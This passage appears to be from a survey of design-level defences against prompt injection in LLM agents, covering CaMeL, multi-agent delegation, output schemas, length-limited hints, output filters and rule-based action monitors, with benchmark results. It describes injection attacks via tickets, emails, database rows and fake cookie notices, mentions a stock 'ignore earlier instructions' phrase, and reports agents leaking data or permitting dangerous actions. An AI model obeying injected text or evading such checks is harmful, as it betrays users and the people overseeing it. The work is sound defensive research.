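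Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant to lose little from planning ahead, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. The plan does have to allow for details that aren't known at the outset. For example, if a user wants to tell their regular collaborators about a holiday, the assistant must first look up who they are and how many emails to send. A hostile email could still get the assistant to include private information in its reply to the attacker. Planning ahead wouldn't prevent this, because the plan already included sending a reply.

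A database assistant loses more, because it normally reads the results of each query to decide whether it needs another. If it isn't allowed to read the results, it can still write a single query and chart the output, but it can't check whether the data answers the question.

### Turning the request into a program

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a Google DeepMind system in which the privileged model writes the whole task as code. A program can include loops and conditions, such as "for each collaborator" or "if the customer is owed a refund", which a list of calls cannot express.

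"Defeating Prompt Injections by Design" describes a gap in the Dual LLM pattern, which Willison acknowledged was new to him. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document Bob requested at their last meeting, and the meeting notes contain both Bob's address and the document's name. The privileged model plans to find the notes, extract the address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model extracts the address, and a hostile line in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent then takes every step the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

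CaMeL deals with this by tracking where each value came from. The privileged model writes its program in a restricted form of Python, a language that current models write well. It sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but nothing the tools return. A custom interpreter, part of the orchestrator, then runs the program one operation at a time. To interpret untrusted text, the program calls the quarantined model like any other function and specifies the type of answer it should return, such as an email address.

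*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), which extends CaMeL, describes the two tags that CaMeL's interpreter attaches to every value. One records the value's sources and the other records who may read it. These tags are CaMeL's capabilities, which, unlike Hardy's, describe data instead of granting authority. Because the interpreter performs each operation itself, it can record that an address extracted from an email depends on the email.

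Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a short Python function that the developer or user has written. The function receives the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy for sending email might allow the call only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source. For any other address, the agent can ask the user to approve the call. This approval is an endorsement, an explicit step that lets untrusted data influence a restricted action.

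### The support ticket as a program

For the support agent, the employee's request is to handle ticket 4127. The privileged model might write this:

```
ticket = read_ticket(4127)
claim  = ask_quarantined_model(
             "Extract the details of the complaint", ticket,
             returns = [category, urgency, refund_due, amount])
reply  = ask_quarantined_model("Draft a reply", ticket, returns = text)
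save_draft(4127, reply)
if claim.refund_due:
    issue_refund(4127, claim.amount)
return {category: claim.category, urgency: claim.urgency}
```

Suppose the ticket contains an instruction to send the shop's customer list to an outside address. The quarantined model may try to follow it, but it has no tools and can only fill in the four fields and write the draft. The interpreter runs only what is in the program, and no line of the program sends the customer list. The privileged model finished writing the program before the agent opened the ticket, so the ticket can't add a call, give the agent a new role or add a field to the final answer.

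Suppose the customer claims a £400 refund in the ticket even though the parcel arrived safely. The quarantined model follows the program's instructions and reports that a £400 refund is due. When the interpreter reaches the refund line, the ticket number is marked as coming from the employee and the amount as coming from the customer. If the shop has a policy that refund amounts must come from its own order records, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the employee; otherwise, the customer receives the £400.

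Looking up the price in the order records would protect the refund amount but not the decision to issue a refund, because `claim.refund_due` also comes from the ticket. To track that dependence, the interpreter has to tag everything done inside the "if" as depending on the ticket too, as CaMeL's strict mode does.

The tag for permitted readers matters when the program handles private data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which analyses agents with machine-checked definitions, includes a plan that drafts a reply with access to private notes. Under attack, the quarantined model copies the notes into the reply, and a Dual LLM agent without tags sends it. With tags, the reply counts as private because the agent computed it from the notes, so the monitor blocks it. The monitor also blocks the reply when there is no attack and the reply reveals nothing private, so a developer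 who wants to send such replies must find another way to clear them.

Isolation also blocks the harmless parts of the ticket. If the customer asks for a reply by email instead of by phone, the request has no effect unless the privileged model included a contact preference among the fields.

### What the guarantee covers

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee in two parts. A control-flow plan is a program, written in advance, that determines which tools run and in what order, for any results the tools may return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it always follows a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. An agent is CaMeL-secure under a set of policies S if it has control-flow integrity and enforces S on every tool call.

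The difference from an ordinary agent is easier to see in symbols. Let t be the trusted text and u the untrusted text.

ordinary agent: next action = model(t, u)

CaMeL: program = model(t), then actions = run(program, u)

In CaMeL, u can change what the program does with its data, but it has no part in writing the program.

The guarantee has several limits. It does not correct false values. Untrusted data can still choose between branches that the program already contains, which researchers call branch steering. The user's request and the output of any tool the developer has marked as trusted both count as trusted, so hostile text in either can shape the program. Policies protect against misuse only if someone has written them. The guarantee also assumes that the interpreter tracks dependencies correctly, which Garby, Gordon and Sands dispute in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026).

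Security researchers use a stricter property called noninterference, which requires that changing the untrusted input never changes the agent's visible behavior. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that branch steering violates it. For the support agent, noninterference without exceptions would be too strict to be useful, because the shop wants the agent to put a complaint about delivery in the delivery category.

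The CaMeL paper acknowledges that the system doesn't fully solve prompt injection. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who are constantly asked for approval may start to accept everything. Willison says he finds security policies hard to reason about even after two decades of work on application security, and that designs which require ordinary users to do it make him nervous.

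CaMeL also checks its policies against only one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates security alerts and must get approval before disconnecting a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached the disconnection, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. Their extension, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a finite-state machine, which is a map of every path the program could take, and checks all the paths against the rules before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends that path to the privileged model so that the model can repair the program. CaMeLoT can also check that the agent eventually completes a required step, such as resolving or escalating every incident it opens. Because it treats a loop as if it might repeat any number of times, it sometimes rejects a safe program.

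### Utility and token costs

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, set CaMeL's published AgentDojo results beside their own tests of other defences, all with GPT-4o.

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| A model that cleans each tool result | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

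CaMeL stopped every attack, but when there was no attack, the agent completed far fewer tasks than it did without CaMeL. The size of this drop is uncertain because Bhagwatkar and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results and used the published ones, which have a margin of about 10 points for task completion without an attack. Under attack, the agent with CaMeL completed slightly more tasks than the undefended agent, which attackers often diverted from its tasks.

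The second model in the last row, which simply removes suspicious text, matched isolation on security and did much better on utility, but it reads the untrusted text, and nothing in the design prevents an attacker from fooling it. The attacks in this comparison were static, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues concluded from how easily defenses succeeded that the benchmarks needed stronger attacks. A score of zero on a fixed set of attacks could reflect either a good filter or a structural guarantee, so the case for CaMeL rests on its structural guarantee rather than its score.

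Other researchers who ran CaMeL have mostly found lower utility. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 29 of AgentDojo's 97 benign tasks and stopped all 629 attacks. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports 37.5% utility for CaMeL on the banking tasks with policies switched on.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues found that, on the median task, CaMeL used 2.82 times the usual number of input tokens and 2.73 times the usual number of output tokens. *CapLite* (2026), which compared defences across 15 models, measured 93,700 tokens per task for CaMeL and 28,000 for the undefended agent, a ratio of about 3.3. Some of CaMeL's tokens could cost less than others, because its creators suggest using a smaller, cheaper model for the quarantined work, since extracting an address is easier than planning a task. That model could run on the user's own computer, and then the company that provides the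 privileged model would never see the user's emails.

Some of the lost utility comes from tasks that don't fit a fixed plan, and some comes from missing descriptions of tool output. An ordinary agent can read a tool's output and work out its structure. CaMeL's privileged model has to write code to handle the output without access to it, so it needs a description of the structure in advance. AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't include one, so both CaMeL's creators and Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add it. A developer has to do this only once for each tool.

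### Agents that call other agents

CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, but developers increasingly have one agent delegate parts of a task to others. In October 2026, Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that a group of agents can lose control-flow integrity even when each agent has it individually.

One experiment used three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2: a coordinator, an agent that could query a database, and an agent that could send emails and Slack messages. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. The database contained a hostile instruction. The privileged models of the coordinator and the database agent never saw it, and each wrote the same program with and without the attack. But the coordinator's program inserted the summary, including the hostile text, into its message to the third agent, which treats messages from the coordinator as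 its user's instructions. The third agent's privileged model read the hostile text as a trusted request and added a call that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. They prove that any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one untrusted source lacks control-flow integrity, unless something restricts the messages between agents. The proof assumes that an agent can be asked to use any of its tools and pass on the result. Suppose one agent has a tool whose output is untrusted. If it supervises another agent, some request will make it use the tool and then send that agent a message based on the result. If it works under another agent, some request will make its supervisor call it once, then call it again with a message based on the first answer. In both cases, untrusted text ends up in an instruction.

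The proposed solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each call between agents two channels. The first carries a plain-language instruction for the receiving agent's privileged model to read. The second carries named values, which that model can use in its program but can't see. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the values keep their tags as they pass between agents. In the example, the first channel would carry an instruction for the third agent to send the supplied content to Julie, and the second would carry the summary.

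To test this, they divided AgentDojo's tools among specialised agents under a coordinator. Each figure in the table is an attack success rate over 949 cases.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
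| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past CaMeL in the individual agents used boundary laundering. Going from 0.2% to zero is a small improvement on these attacks, and the job-applicant example is better evidence that the gap matters when an attacker targets it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading that as general robustness, because stronger adaptive attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in a large public competition. They ran all the CaMeL agents without security policies, so the table measures only the protection from fixing the program in advance.

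On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for teams of agents, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the drops were 13.4 points with CaMeL and a further 0.85 with multi-CaMeL. This suggests that isolation reduces success rates less as models get better at planning, although the trend wasn't perfectly regular.

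Some failures came from programs that couldn't react to an unexpected answer. For example, an agent that had no data for the requested dates might return data for nearby dates, and the program above it would continue without accounting for the change. Multi-CaMeL also covers only strict hierarchies, where each agent takes instructions from one other agent. Extending it to agents that talk as equals or share a memory would need further work.

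### Agents that operate a screen

Isolation seems least suited to agents that use a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. They normally take a new screenshot before each action, and screenshots of web pages contain untrusted text. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, 2026) tested whether a model could plan such a task without seeing the screen.

In this design, the privileged model writes one large program meant to handle whatever might appear on the screen. The program calls a quarantined vision model to describe the screen. It then calls a quarantined model to check the description against a prediction, such as that a login page is open, and return true or false. The interpreter uses that answer to choose a branch that the privileged model has already written. When the program needs to click on something, the vision model supplies the coordinates.

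These programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls for the AgentDojo programs, and about half of each program consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. On 60 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer work, the system succeeded on 58.3% with the checking step and 18.3% with a generic prompt and no checking step, allowing three attempts per task.

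Foerster and colleagues report that their system retained up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. With one attempt, the system retained 28%. They also report a 19% improvement for a small open model, from 24.4% of tasks to 29.0%, but that result also allowed three attempts per task. An agent that books a flight can't usually try five times and keep the best result, so the single-attempt figures are closer to what a user would experience. The choice of privileged model made more difference than the choice of vision model, which gives some reason to expect these figures to rise.

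Token use was 1.88 times that of the undefended agent. Foerster and colleagues also adapted Fides, a related design that calls the privileged model at every step but hides the tool results from it. Its success rates were similar, but it used 29.6 times as many tokens because each call repeated the whole history.

The privileged model's program can't include an action that an attacker invented, but branch steering is a bigger problem when an agent operates a screen than when it calls functions. Most programs for web tasks include a routine for closing cookie notices. An advertisement that looks like a cookie notice can cause the vision model to return the advertisement's coordinates, and the program then clicks through to the attacker's site. CaMeL's policies can check whether an email address is trusted, but they help little with a click, which is only a pair of coordinates whose meaning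 depends on what is on the screen.

Foerster and colleagues tried two further defences, comparing the vision model's answer with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm it. Their attacks got past both, and the second defence raised total token use to 6.57 times the original. Routines that appear in nearly every program are the easiest to attack. To hijack something specific, such as a bank transfer, attackers would need to predict that part of the program and corrupt several of the vision model's answers in a coordinated way.

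## Fixing the output format: what a model that reads untrusted text may return

CaMeL's privileged model writes its whole program before the agent opens the ticket, but that doesn't suit every job. An agent that fixes software bugs, for example, has to choose its next step based on a bug report, which a stranger may have written. The model that acts therefore needs some information about the untrusted content. In a split design, it receives only what the quarantined model returns, so the format allowed for that output limits what an attacker can pass on.

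Developers usually fix a model's output format so that other programs can read the answer. When the model reads untrusted text, the format also works as a security boundary. Suppose a quarantined model reads a customer's ticket and returns only a category and an urgency level. The privileged model, which can issue refunds, sees only those two values. The customer can influence which values it receives but can't send it a sentence.

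### Enforcing a format in code

The developer starts with a schema, a description of the allowed answer that code can check. The support agent's schema would list two fields, the permitted values of each, and a rule against extra fields. If the schema appears only in the prompt, the model may not follow it.

Few researchers have directly measured how often untrusted content changes a required format. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models turn industrial documents, such as safety data sheets and supplier quotes, into structured records. Some trials included an instruction to use a different structure. It succeeded 61% of the time when placed inside the source document and 71% when placed at the end of the prompt. The rate was 1% for Claude Sonnet, 46% for GPT-4o, and much higher for three small open-weight models. Watson and colleagues gave the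 models the schema as text and describe no code that enforced it, so these figures apply when a developer requests a format without enforcing it.

*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) reports a similar weakness in an application that fetches web addresses. A prompt that listed the allowed addresses stopped four direct attacks on every model tested, but gave inconsistent results against an indirect attack.

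Code can enforce the schema after the model finishes writing or while it writes, which is called constrained decoding. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The code works out which tokens could continue a valid answer, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and picks from the rest. When the support agent's model reaches the category field, the code allows only tokens that begin one of the five category names, so the model can't write free text there even if a ticket pushes it strongly to do so.

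Validation happens after the model finishes. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a paper on models that detect phishing pages, describes a validator that checks the JSON structure and looks for missing or unexpected fields and wrong types or values. It repairs small formatting errors and treats major violations as possible signs of manipulation. An attacker who can't change the model's verdict on a page might still corrupt the format, leaving the program that should block the page unable to read the verdict.

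Constrained decoding removes that warning sign, because a model that would have written an essay has to pick a category instead. With validation, the developer must decide what happens to a rejected answer. Asking the model again often fixes an ordinary mistake, but it also gives a malicious ticket another chance to work, and a ticket that makes every answer invalid could keep the agent retrying indefinitely. The orchestrator needs a limit on retries and a fallback, such as passing the ticket to an employee. It also shouldn't quote the rejected answer in an error message to the privileged model, since that would deliver the attacker's text.

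### How much fits through

Five categories and three urgency levels allow 5 × 3 = 15 answers. According to *The LLMbda Calculus*, accepting a value from a fixed set of n values lets at most log₂ n bits of the attacker's choice across the boundary. For 15 answers that is about 3.9 bits, which is less than one freely chosen letter of the alphabet (4.7 bits). The total grows with each field the developer adds:

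| What the quarantined model returns | Possible answers | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Category and urgency | 15 | 3.9 |
| The same, plus whether a refund is due | 30 | 4.9 |
| The same, plus an amount from £0 to £999 | 30,000 | 14.9 |
| The same, plus a 500-character summary | 30,000 × 95⁵⁰⁰ | about 3,300 |

The last row assumes the 95 printable characters of a standard English keyboard. Most of those summaries would be gibberish, but 500 characters is enough for an instruction to misuse the refund tool. A free-text field can therefore carry an injected instruction even when the JSON is valid, because the validator only checks that the field contains text.

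The bound holds only if the developer writes the list of values into the code, rather than supplying it while the agent runs. In the version that *The LLMbda Calculus* describes, the program continues when a value isn't on the list, but the value stays marked as untrusted, so any tool that requires trusted data will reject it. This works for category labels and yes-or-no answers, but not for account numbers or email subject lines.

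The number of bits a model can return measures how much information an attacker can pass on, but not how much harm that information can do. For example, an attacker who controls a single bit could change the model's answer about whether a refund is due.

### A valid answer can be wrong

Watson and colleagues tried both to change the format and to falsify values within it, such as a quoted price. Falsifying values worked far more often, in 45% of trials with Claude Sonnet and 100% with GPT-4o. They suggest that a false correction resembles something a real user might send. A false price is still a valid number, so a schema check would accept it.

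*Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) studied a model that can't write free text. The model, Jev, made by TypeSafe AI, takes a description of a situation and a list of options, and returns its choice, along with a probability for each option. Wu and Lim rebuilt 510 cases from InjecAgent, an older benchmark of attacks on agents. In the main tests, Jev chose between finishing the user's task, using the user's tool again, and calling the tool the attacker wanted.

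The original attacks raised the average probability of the attacker's option by 0.043, but Jev chose that option in only nine cases (1.8%). Adding a stock phrase telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions reduced this to zero. Wu and Lim then let an automated attacker see the probabilities and try 24 rewrites per case. Its success rate, checked with fresh calls, reached 3.5%.

Those rates are low, but they may not apply to a support agent. The attacks succeeded mostly when the choice was already close or the attacker controlled most of the text that Jev read. In the 468 cases with neither feature, only one attack succeeded. A support ticket has both features fairly often, since the customer writes all of it and the choice between two urgency levels can easily be close.

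### Passing only numbers and choices

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, built three agents in which the quarantined model may send the privileged model only whole numbers, decimal numbers, true-or-false values, and choices from a list that the developer has vetted. One answer can combine several of these, and the model provider's structured-output feature enforces the schema. Free text can be passed only as a named value whose contents the privileged model can't see, as in the Dual LLM pattern.

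Jacob and colleagues also cap the length of any list, because a long list of harmless values could encode a message. The same reasoning applies to the size of numbers, since a number with hundreds of digits could encode a sentence.

Their shopping agent works in WebShop, a simulated store. The quarantined model reads each customer review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The privileged model sees the number of reviews and the median of each score. With enough reviews, taking the median limits the effect of a lying reviewer or an injected instruction. But the privileged model still reads the rest of the product page, so this design does not protect against a hostile seller.

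The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email. The quarantined model turns the other person's emails into a list of proposed times, chosen from fixed one-hour slots. The privileged model then compares these times with the user's calendar.

The bug-fixing agent has the most elaborate contract. Its quarantined model reads the bug report and returns one of about 50 types of bug, one of three sizes of repair, and a list of suspicious places in the code. Each entry in the list has a file number, a first and last line, and a role chosen from a list. The file number refers to a numbered list of the project's files, so the quarantined model never has to send a file name. A planning model that hasn't read the report then writes three repair plans. A judge that has read the report returns the number of the best plan, so the report can influence which plan is chosen without adding any words to the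 plan.

| Agent | Utility, undefended | Utility, defended | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (GPT-4o) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Calendar (GPT-4o) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0.0% |
| Bug fixing (GPT-5.2) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0.0% |

The defence did not measurably reduce task success where a few numbers or times contained everything the privileged model needed. The bug-fixing agent succeeded about a third less often with the defence, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to how much real bug reports explain in ordinary prose. Designing its contract also took considerable testing, which a developer would have to repeat for each new kind of task.

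The zeros apply only to a specific kind of attack. For the bug-fixing agent, Jacob and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the agent created an extra file that the injection called for. Their definition of prompt injection excludes misleading information, though they acknowledge that it can do harm. A hostile report could send the agent to the wrong lines of code or lead the judge to pick the worst plan, and a check for an extra file wouldn't detect either.

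### A reader and an actor in OpenClaw

*Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (Cheng and Tsao, 2026) tested a looser contract on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. The attacks came from LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft challenge that collected 461,640 attempts to make an email assistant send unauthorised messages. Filtering for successful attacks and removing duplicates left 22,899. The test set was the 649 of these (2.83%) that still worked on a single OpenClaw agent running GPT-5-mini.

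The defence has two parts. One splits the agent into a reader, which sees the emails and can only store a summary, and an actor, which sees the summary and can send email. The other requires the summary to be JSON, with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items. Cheng and Tsao tested each part alone, then both together.

| Setup | Successful attacks out of 649 | Attack success rate |
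|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 649 | 100% |
| Single agent with JSON | 92 | 14.18% |
| Reader and actor without JSON | 2 | 0.31% |
| Reader and actor with JSON | 0 | 0% |

Splitting the agent mattered much more than requiring JSON output. With JSON alone, the model that reads a hostile email can still send email. The format did seem to help somewhat, and *ToolHazard* (2026) found a related effect for model input. Attacks succeeded substantially less often when tools returned JSON or YAML instead of free-form text.

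The first row shows 100% because Cheng and Tsao selected only attacks that had already worked on the single agent. Some of these might have failed on a second try even without a defence, so the improvement in the other rows may be partly due to chance.

The zero in the last row was also achieved with an open channel. Two of the JSON fields hold free text, and injected content reached the reader's summaries in 63.7% of cases. A validator looked for email addresses, fragments of tool calls and common attack phrases, but Cheng and Tsao set it to log matches without blocking them. The actor therefore received many of the injections in summarised form and didn't act on them. That is encouraging evidence about how GPT-5-mini treats a summary, but this protection depends on the model's behaviour in a way that a list of 15 permitted answers does not. The attacks were also static and written for a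 different email assistant, and Cheng and Tsao did not test attacks designed to survive summarisation.

### Limiting the length of free text

A developer who needs free text can at least keep it short. Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Twin Agent*, describe a design in which an Explore Agent reads the untrusted content and sends brief hints to a Safe Agent, which carries out the actions. The Explore Agent also sees everything the Safe Agent has done so far, so it can leave out what the Safe Agent already knows and send only what the next step requires. In symbols, the ideal hint H is the one that minimises

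D( π(T, H, I), π(T, U, I) ), with length(H) ≤ b

Here T is the trusted text, U the untrusted text and I the history of the work so far. π gives the action a model would choose based on its input, D measures how different two actions are, and b is the length limit. The best hint is the one that brings the Safe Agent's action closest to what an undefended agent would have done. Instead of computing this hint, Hu and colleagues prompt the Explore Agent to send only the missing information and enforce the length limit in code, at 100 characters for some tasks and 200 for others.

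By the earlier calculation, 100 characters can carry about 657 bits, roughly 170 times as much as a choice among the support agent's 15 answers. Many harmful instructions would fit in 100 characters, and the Safe Agent can receive a new hint at every step. The design relies on the assumption that attacks on the strongest models usually have to be long, and that an attacker will rarely find a short one that both deceives the Safe Agent and gets past a detector that screens each hint.

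Twin Agent performed well against static attacks. On 232 bug-fixing tasks with GPT-5.2, it completed 62.5% and no attack succeeded, while the undefended agent completed 61.2% and 97.0% of attacks succeeded. A version that allowed no hints completed none, which shows how much this kind of work depends on the report. On AgentDojo with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Twin Agent's utility was 62.9% and its attack success rate was 0.1%. CaMeL's utility in the same test was 30.9%, though Hu and colleagues reduced its retries to save money. Twin Agent was less successful on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, where utility fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

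Hu and colleagues then attacked their own design on the bug-fixing tasks. They used an automated attacker to search for hints that would make the Safe Agent take a harmful action, and added text to the bug reports to make the Explore Agent forward those hints. In a separate test, the Explore Agent forwarded them every time. Hostile hints got past the detector in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the harmful action in 11 tasks, or 4.7% of the 232.

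When they reran those 11 tasks five times each, none of the 55 attempts succeeded, so they describe the failures as random. But an attacker who can file many reports can still exploit a small chance of random failure.

Longer hints improved utility but also made attacks more successful, so developers can trade utility against security by changing the length limit. With hints of up to 100 characters, Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as the undefended agent. It also kept more utility on bug fixing than the numbers-and-choices contract did, although the two studies used different selections of tasks. However, its security depends on an assumption about what short texts can do instead of a structural limit, and Hu and colleagues state that they offer no formal guarantee.

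### Searching the output for secrets

Code can also check free text for things that should never appear in it. Deep, Emmons and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* in April 2026. They put three secrets, including an access token, in a model's system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them under nine configurations, including one with no defence. The attacker sent ten messages per round and used the responses to improve its next attempts. It acted as a hostile user, so the experiment doesn't cover instructions hidden in retrieved content.

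One defence was an output filter that blocks any response containing passages from the system prompt. Nothing leaked in three 500-round runs with the filter alone, or in three more with all the defences combined. The paper puts the total at 15,000 attacks, though six runs of 5,000 attacks each would make 30,000.

Each of the other defences, used alone, eventually let through all three secrets or nearly the whole prompt. Screening the user's messages failed after 39 rounds, written security rules after 49, explaining an instruction hierarchy in the prompt after 247, and repeating the security rules at both ends of the prompt after 277. Combining all the defences except the filter worked much better than any of them alone. With that combination, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, and the leaks were minor.

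The filter's perfect record is partly due to how Deep and colleagues measured leaks. Their scoring program, like the filter, looked for exact matches with the system prompt, so a response that encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter could pass the filter and also count as no leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching misses encoded and paraphrased secrets. Most of them work for Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

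Even so, an attacker's instructions can't change how an exact-match check works. The check is possible because the developer knows the secret in advance and can give the code a copy to compare with each response. The code has no such copy of the right category for a new support ticket, because the shop relies on the model to work out that category.

Some answers fall between these two cases because another source can confirm them. Watson and colleagues therefore recommend checking generated documents against several sources. For example, the shop can check a refund amount against its order records, but no record shows how urgent a complaint is.

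## The case for checking each action with rules outside the model

An agent's actions reach the orchestrator as a tool name and a list of arguments, so code can check them before they run. A shop's code can similarly compare a refund amount with order records because the amount arrives as a number in a named field. Some researchers therefore let the model read and propose anything, and have code decide which proposals run.

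On this view, how the model interprets a ticket hardly matters, because the check doesn't use the ticket's text. An attacker therefore can't make the check more lenient by rewording the ticket. Unlike in CaMeL, the agent can still read the ticket before choosing its next step. A developer can often insert the check between an existing agent and its tools without rebuilding either.

In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested the alternative of putting the rule in the prompt. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were given a system prompt that required explicit approval before any dangerous action. Together, the models permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations. This overstates how often they would have acted without asking, because Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone might approve its own request.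 The models were also inconsistent. Even at the least random setting, five runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model.

### What the check has to guarantee

The idea of a reference monitor dates from the 1970s, and Narisetty and colleagues use its three requirements as a checklist for agents. The monitor must always be invoked, be tamperproof, and be small enough to verify.

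"Always invoked" means that every action goes through the check. The shop hasn't met this requirement if its support agent has a checked refund tool but can also reach the payment system from a command line. "Tamperproof" means that neither the model nor anything it reads can alter the check or its rules. "Small enough to verify" means that people can examine all of it, which nobody can do with a language model. Narisetty and colleagues note that this last requirement is harder to meet if an LLM writes the rules, even when code makes the decisions.

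Biba's 1977 integrity model provides a policy for the monitor to enforce. It gives every program and piece of data an integrity level. In the version that Narisetty and colleagues apply to agents, a program that reads data below its own level drops to that data's level, and no program may change anything above its current level. The support agent starts at the shop's level and drops to a stranger's level when it reads the ticket. Issuing a refund requires the shop's level, so the monitor blocks it. The policy needs both rules, because the ban on changing higher-level things stops the refund only after the agent's level has dropped, and the drop alone blocks nothing. Low-level data can influence a high-level action only through endorsement, such as an employee's approval.

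Applied strictly, these rules would stop the agent from issuing a refund on any ticket it had read. Much of the work on action checks is aimed at keeping the protection without blocking legitimate actions.

### Rules over tool names and arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a small language for rules about tool calls. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the arguments. A condition can compare numbers, look for a value on a list, match a text pattern or combine several tests. A rule can also specify what follows a blocked call. The orchestrator can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message so that the agent tries something else. In simplified notation, the support agent's rules might be:

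```
The shop's fixed rules
  allow   search_help_pages
  forbid  issue_refund  when amount > 50    fallback: ask the employee

Rules for this task
  allow   read_ticket   when id == 4127
  allow   save_draft    when id == 4127
  allow   issue_refund  when id == 4127 and amount <= 50
```

Within each set, the code checks the forbid rules before the allow rules, and it blocks any call that no rule covers. It allows a £40 refund on ticket 4127, sends a request for a £400 refund to the employee, and blocks a £40 refund on another ticket. If text in the ticket causes the model to call a tool that exports the customer list, the code blocks that call too, because no rule covers the tool.

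A list like this, which forbids anything not on it, is called an allowlist. The list and the refund limit are in a file that the orchestrator reads, so no text in a ticket can change them. An agent that can edit files or run commands needs another barrier, because it might be able to edit the rules. Jing keeps the rules and the checking code where the agent has no write access. It also stores a digital fingerprint of each in a place the agent can't reach, so that any later change is detectable.

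### Who may change the rules

In Progent, people write the fixed rules. An organisation, a developer and a user can each supply a layer of rules, and a lower layer can't allow a call that a higher layer forbids. A refund limit belongs in one of these layers and has to be an explicit forbid rule, because a call that the fixed rules don't mention passes down to the rules for the task.

Nobody could write task rules by hand for every possible request, so an LLM writes them. It reads the user's request and the tool descriptions before the agent has read anything untrusted. But the first set of rules may be too narrow. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first, the agent is allowed only to search for that email. To complete the list, it needs permission to read other emails and post a summary on Slack. One of those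 emails contains an injection that also requires a new permission, and the request for it arrives by the same route as the legitimate one.

Progent handles this by letting the LLM propose new rules and having a solver compare them with the old ones. The solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that the rules P allow. New rules P′ are a narrowing if

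A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and the orchestrator applies them automatically. Otherwise they are an expansion, which needs approval.

Suppose the current rules allow refunds of up to £50. The agent reads an order record for a £20 item, and the LLM proposes a limit of £20. The current rules already allow every refund up to £20, so the new limit takes effect. The agent then reads a ticket that claims a manager's approval, and the LLM proposes a limit of £400. The solver finds a call that only the proposed rules allow, such as a £300 refund, so the proposal waits for approval. This check doesn't depend on whether the ticket is convincing. Even if someone approved the proposal, the shop's fixed rule would send any refund over £50 to the employee.

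The set of permitted calls can only shrink between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. They tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench, which has ten agent scenarios and five attack templates. GPT-4o was the agent and also wrote the rules.

| Configuration | Attack success, AgentDojo | Attack success, Agent Security Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% | 70.3% |
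| Initial rules, never updated | 2.5% | not reported |
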